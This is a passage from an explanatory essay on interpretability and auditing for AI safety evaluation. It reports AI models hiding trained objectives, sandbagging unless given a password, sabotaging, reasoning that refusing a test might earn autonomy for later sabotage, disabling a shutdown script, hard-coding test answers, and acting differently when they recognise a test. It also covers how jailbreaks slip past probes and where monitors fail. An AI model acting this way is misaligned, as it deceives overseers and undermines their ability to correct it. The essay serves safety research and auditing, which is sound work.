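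| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe using short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
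| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores +5, and each of 900,000 tokens of harmless code scores −1. The request alone averages +5, but the whole prompt averages almost exactly −1. The network may still represent the harmful request just as clearly, even though the probe's average doesn't reveal it.

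Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt contains many passages that could each score highly. Kramár and colleagues therefore developed a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The weights depend on the activations, so the most informative tokens can count for more. The probe worked well on long prompts even though it was trained without any long examples.

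The improved probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues accept that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, but their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

Using internal evidence neither guaranteed nor prevented success on new inputs. Flash Lite, which worked from the text alone, also missed far more attacks when the prompts were long. The better probes benefited from the researchers anticipating long prompts and designing or training the probes to handle them.

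### Many circuits in one small network

In the cases so far, an explanation stopped holding when the inputs changed. Researchers can also find several incompatible explanations that all pass their tests on the same inputs. Moore's theorem concerns machines that a tester can't open, but this problem remains even when researchers can look inside a network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps.

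They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two descriptions give the same answers through different intermediate steps. To test for an algorithm, the researchers matched each step to a group of units, changed the value of a step, made the corresponding change to the units, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect agreement, some for each.

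As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. The researchers also trained a network with about 117,000 connections to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

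Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to predict. All 85 circuits compute XOR correctly, so someone who needs only the outputs can use any of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may not need to be unique if they help people predict and control a system.

But the circuits may lead to different predictions about unusual inputs, such as values far from 0 and 1, or about changes to the network. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit and deletes a unit in it to remove the behaviour. The behaviour may survive if another circuit can produce it without that unit, because the test showed only that the first circuit was sufficient on its own, not that the network depended on it. This problem is more serious than choosing between two descriptions of the same process, and it resembles the risk with the clock and pizza networks, where a change that suits one algorithm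 may damage the other.

Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because in these experiments it still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. They accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but think anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear at scale.

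### Proving how accurate a network is

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a small network works to prove a minimum for its accuracy over all possible inputs. Such a proof has to account for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a behavioural test can cover them all and measure the network's exact accuracy. But with ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to run.

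Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found a simple mechanism. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number's size multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input contains 30 and 40, the 40 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as the 30. If it contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention, so the network has much less margin for error.

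To turn this into a proof, the researchers separated the weights that set the attention from those that copy the numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so they could assume the worst order without weakening the proof much. They then needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the largest number scores highest by a wide enough margin in the relevant simple cases, it must also score highest in sequences that combine them.

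The table gives the results for three levels of explanation. The guaranteed accuracy is an average over 151 networks trained from different random starting points.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Separate attention from copying | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

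The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour the explanation does not determine. Without knowing the mechanism, someone has to look up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Knowing the mechanism greatly reduces that number.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding by the number of dimensions a proof leaves unexplained, with fewer meaning that the proof uses more of the mechanism. They judged the proofs by their length and by the tightness of the bound, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the real one. They needed both criteria because anyone can prove in one line that a network's accuracy is at least 0%, and running every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding. A short proof with a tight bound requires an explanation that is both simple and accurate. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, they found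 that shorter proofs used more knowledge of the mechanism. They also found some evidence that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of similar length.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to assess explanations found by other methods. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. In principle, the same procedure could rank rival circuits like those in the XOR network, since an explanation that leaves out something important should give a weaker guarantee.

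The researchers found the mechanism by studying one network closely, then confirmed the same pattern in all 151 networks. They also tested their method on 604 more networks that handled different quantities of numbers. This is much better evidence of generalisation than a label based on the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, although all these networks had similar designs and performed a very simple task.

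A proof covers inputs that nobody has run, but only those in the set it describes. An average accuracy of at least 95.31% on random sequences allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible sequences. If users sent only those sequences, the guarantee would not ensure a single correct answer. The method can handle other known mixes of inputs, but someone has to specify the mix and recalculate the bound.

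The main obstacle to proofs for larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Suppose a network has 100 small unexplained effects, each of which can raise or lower a score by one point. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about ten points. A proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a total of 100. If the right answer leads by 50 points, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't establish this. In the real experiments, one short proof that handled the unexplained parts crudely guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Gemma 2 9B has about a million times as many weights as these networks, and errors can accumulate across its many layers.

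### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

Proving that a model has high average accuracy may also not help an evaluator who worries about a very rare disaster. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to estimate the probability of a model output that is too rare to appear in a random sample. They assumed that the evaluator can specify exactly how likely each input is.

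One of Wu and Hilton's approaches is importance sampling, in which the evaluator favours inputs that tend to produce the output and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when two particular words appear, and each appears independently in one request in 10,000. The true probability is 1 in 100 million. If the evaluator makes each word appear in one request in ten, she will see the answer in one request in 100. Each word is now 1,000 times as common as it should be, so the pair is a million times as common, and she divides by a million to recover the true probability. Wu and Hilton used information from inside the network to find which inputs to favour.

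Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require an input that triggers the output. The evaluator runs the network on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal scores, and calculates how often the rare output would score highest. Suppose the rare output's score is on average 11 points below the highest score, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a bell curve, the rare output will score highest about twice in 100 million runs. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated from ordinary cases to rare ones, but they used the probabilities of the model's outputs across many requests.

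Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on small language models with one to four layers. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. It used internal information to search for dangerous inputs, without a full explanation of how the network produced the output.

This kind of search can fail if the network's responses to wrong inputs give no clue to the right one, as with the six-digit lock. Activation extrapolation avoids the search but assumes that rare cases follow the same distribution as ordinary ones. A mechanism that stays inactive until it receives the right code would violate that assumption, and scores from ordinary inputs might not reveal this.

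## What can partial knowledge of the internals add to an evaluation?

Evaluators of large models lack a complete account of the mechanism, as Wu and Hilton did with their small networks. They can still record activations, run probes and label some latents. Researchers have measured how much this partial knowledge helps by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

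In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" of this kind. They gave a language model the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents about supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and to conceal its objective when questioned. The model also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

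Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers. As *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts, the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The searches helped because the data included invented documents that described the quirks in plain words. An auditor who noticed that a recipe request activated latents related to reward models could search the documents for reward models. The data could also help her decide whether chocolate in a soup was an isolated oddity or part of a wider pattern. However, if a model picked up an unwanted objective by accident, its training data would probably not contain a description of that objective.

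*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the game as evidence that interpretability tools help auditors. But the losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them it needed.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a later version in which AI agents replaced the human teams, so that researchers could repeat the game and vary the tools. An agent with chat, data and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data searches were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

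### Internal tools against better prompting

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the comparison from one model to 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The method that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. Combining these options gave four versions of each behaviour.

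An AI investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model completes raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the model continues an answer begun for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri's tests | 30.9% |
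| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are behavioural, and they worked well because a second model generated many varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than chat.

Tools that used the model's activations helped with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models given the stronger training, the investigator did three or four percentage points worse with these tools than without them. For the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

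One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when the model completed raw text. Another hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and none of the internal tools helped to find it. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

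The internal tools sometimes produced evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model, for example, wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder's latents pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. The tools' low scores may therefore be partly due to the investigator, and a more capable one might get more from them.

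*AuditBench* also favours behavioural tools. It confirms that every model displays its hidden behaviour in scenarios written to bring it out, so a suitable prompt would always reveal something. The results therefore provide little evidence about objectives that never affect behaviour in any test an auditor can run. And since every model in the benchmark hides something, the investigator never has to establish that a model has no hidden behaviour.

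### Innocent models that look guilty

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested auditors on models that sandbag, meaning they conceal an ability during an evaluation, and on models that do not. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three others harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes. They identified one of the sandbagging models but missed the other, and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging.

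The probes were more informative than the behavioural methods, but the harmless oddities triggered false alarms. The auditors also found the probe results hard to interpret and had little basis for deciding how much to trust them. After another 80 hours, during which they could train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Training was much better at revealing what the models could do. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. That doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model has the ability, but she needs an example from the right test, because training on other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock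 than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

Behavioural methods did well against models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that were not saboteurs. Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher given two hours with the results classified all five models correctly. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because thousands of less serious faults obscured the evidence against the other two. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A clean result from such an audit is therefore good evidence that a model is not openly sabotaging work, but much weaker evidence if the model might be careful to avoid detection.

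### Changing a model's recognition of a test

Internal access also lets evaluators change a model's activations so that it treats a scenario more like real use, while the scenario itself stays the same. Rewriting the prompt can't do this as cleanly, because it may also change how tempting it is to misbehave.

Anthropic used partial knowledge of a model's internals when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes the audit. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of activations associated with a concept, which is usually found by taking the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts. When they subtracted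 the vector for being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

In the formula for the Evaluation Differential, this intervention lowers *r*(test), the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose steering reduces that share from 100% to 50% and has no other effect. If the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, an overall rate of 8% means it misbehaves in 16% of the tests it doesn't recognise. The intervention reduced Sonnet 4.5's recognition only partly, so the 8% may understate how often the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test. The 8% also doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, where tempting situations are much rarer than in these tests.

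Steering can have other effects, too. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Subtracting a vector might likewise cause misbehaviour by disturbing the model in some unrelated way. An evaluator can check for this by subtracting an equally large vector for an irrelevant concept. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the first result is not evidence that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour.

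The researchers did not need to know how the model detects a test or how that detection affects its decisions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods, because steering worked better than more complex ones.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator can read this text like any other output, but it also influences the answer, because a model produces each token partly from the text before it. Written reasoning is therefore closer to the process behind the answer than the answer itself is.

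A model's written reasoning can reveal motives that its actions don't, as it did with one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs. In a simulated conversation, an employee cited a non-existent emergency code and demanded that the model release another AI system outside the company. The model refused, and an evaluator who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. But the model had written in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, and that if this was a test, refusing might earn it more autonomy for sabotage later.

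A model's reasoning can also suggest an innocent explanation for its behaviour. Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems to solve and warned it that asking for the next problem would cause it to be shut down. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They tested the explanation by changing the prompt, so their conclusion did not depend on the reasoning being an accurate record.

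A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence when it contains nothing suspicious. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers did not match its computation, and models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which probes showed that the tendency to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer. A model that has learned directly to underperform, like those in the sandbagging game, may not write down a plan to do so. If developers penalise incriminating reasoning during training, they may teach the model to leave it out. Written reasoning is likely to be most dependable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down the steps.

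### Better behavioural tests or evidence from inside?

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI agents need much richer behavioural tests. Two negotiators might win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. In the paper's notation, they have the same score *M* but differ in a property φ that matters. A good behavioural test adds a measure *B*, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ does. For agents that repair programs, *B* might describe the size and structure of the changes, which could distinguish a real repair from one that only passes the tests.

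Experimenters can also find what causes a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Cherep and colleagues describe a system that intercepts web pages and alters one feature at a time, such as a product's price or rating, before a shopping agent receives them. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every feature the researchers varied.

They accept that interpretability can establish causes inside a system, but think it is hard to turn such findings into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. The simplified bracket networks and the probes that failed on long prompts support this view. They see the two approaches as complementary, with behavioural tests identifying a pattern and interpretability explaining how the model produces it.

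However, *B* can exist only if the difference between the agents shows up in the actions a tester observes. Seth and Sankarapu's main argument concerns cases where it doesn't, because a model that conceals an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as one that has no hidden objective. They accept behavioural evidence for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability. But they object that governments now also want assurance about hidden objectives and catastrophic risks, while still relying mostly on behavioural tests and documentation. The Californian law SB-53 addresses catastrophic risk, as an earlier bill did, but drops that bill's requirement for an outside judgement of safety.

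Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to have enough access to run probes, patch activations and compare a model before and after training. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a probe this accurate would not be enough to establish that a model is deceptive. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million responses the probe would flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, leaving someone to investigate about a hundred false alarms for each real case.

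A defender of behavioural testing could also correctly reply that internal evidence has the same gap. Researchers train a probe on kinds of deception they already know, and the probe might classify a different kind as honesty. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to verify the absence of a hidden objective. Their argument establishes that clean behavioural tests can't prove this absence either, but such tests do lower the probability of any objective that would have affected behaviour in them.

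### Useful tools or complete understanding?

Researchers who want internal evidence disagree about what to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the field, including a pragmatic one and an ambitious one.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team found progress disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long chains of reasoning. The team now starts from a task with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal. It first tries prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and develops something more complicated only if these fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring but work, and that several kinds of evidence are needed to build confidence that a system is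 safe.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fuller understanding. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to changing a program's settings until it works, without knowing why the fix worked or when it will fail. Future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond current models. Someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to see which changes would break it.

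Gao also thinks progress has been faster than the pessimists say. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. He and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models with sparse connections, and they haven't yet done it for existing models. Gao admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

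One commenter on Gao's essay replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that overlooking a small structure could invalidate an explanation. The commenter still thought that many ambitious projects were more likely to remain useful for very different systems. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if the pragmatic approach requires interpretability to beat behavioural methods on every task, the research that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it adds little understanding.

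The *AuditBench* results partly support Gao's concern, because tools that helped with one group of models were useless or harmful with another, though all the models came from the same original network. Evaluators therefore can't trust a tool that worked before a change in training until they test it again. Nobody yet has a deep explanation of a large model, so we can't compare how well one would perform after such a change. An evaluator who has to make a release decision this month must use existing tools, but can at least check them on models trained in several different ways.

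### Evidence for different kinds of claim

Seth and Sankarapu match types of evidence to types of claim. The table does the same for the claims evaluators most often have to make.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence needed | What other evidence can add | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task | Fair successes, with logs that rule out shortcuts | Usually little, though internals may expose a shortcut | Whether it succeeds under other conditions |
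| The model can't do a task | Real attempts that fail despite strong elicitation | Fine-tuning on a few correct examples, or probes for sandbagging | A better method that nobody has tried |
| The model does something at a certain rate in use | Replays of real use before release, and monitoring after it | Steering, to see whether the rate depends on recognising a test | New users, new tools and very rare failures |
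| The model has no hidden objective | Broad audits by methods that have found hidden objectives before | Training data, written reasoning, probes and comparisons before and after training | An objective unlike any the auditors have practised on |

An audit can't prove that a model has no hidden objective, but evaluators can estimate how much a clean result should reassure them. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and the audit never flags a model that has none. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group of models, a clean result lowers it only to 8%.

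An internal method may help even if it is worse on average than the behavioural one. Suppose a probe would expose half of the models that the first audit misses. A clean result from both then lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 4.5% to 2.3%. If the probe exposes only models that the first audit would have caught, the probability stays at 4.5%, however accurate the probe looks by itself. Evaluators therefore need to know which hidden objectives each tool finds, as well as how many.
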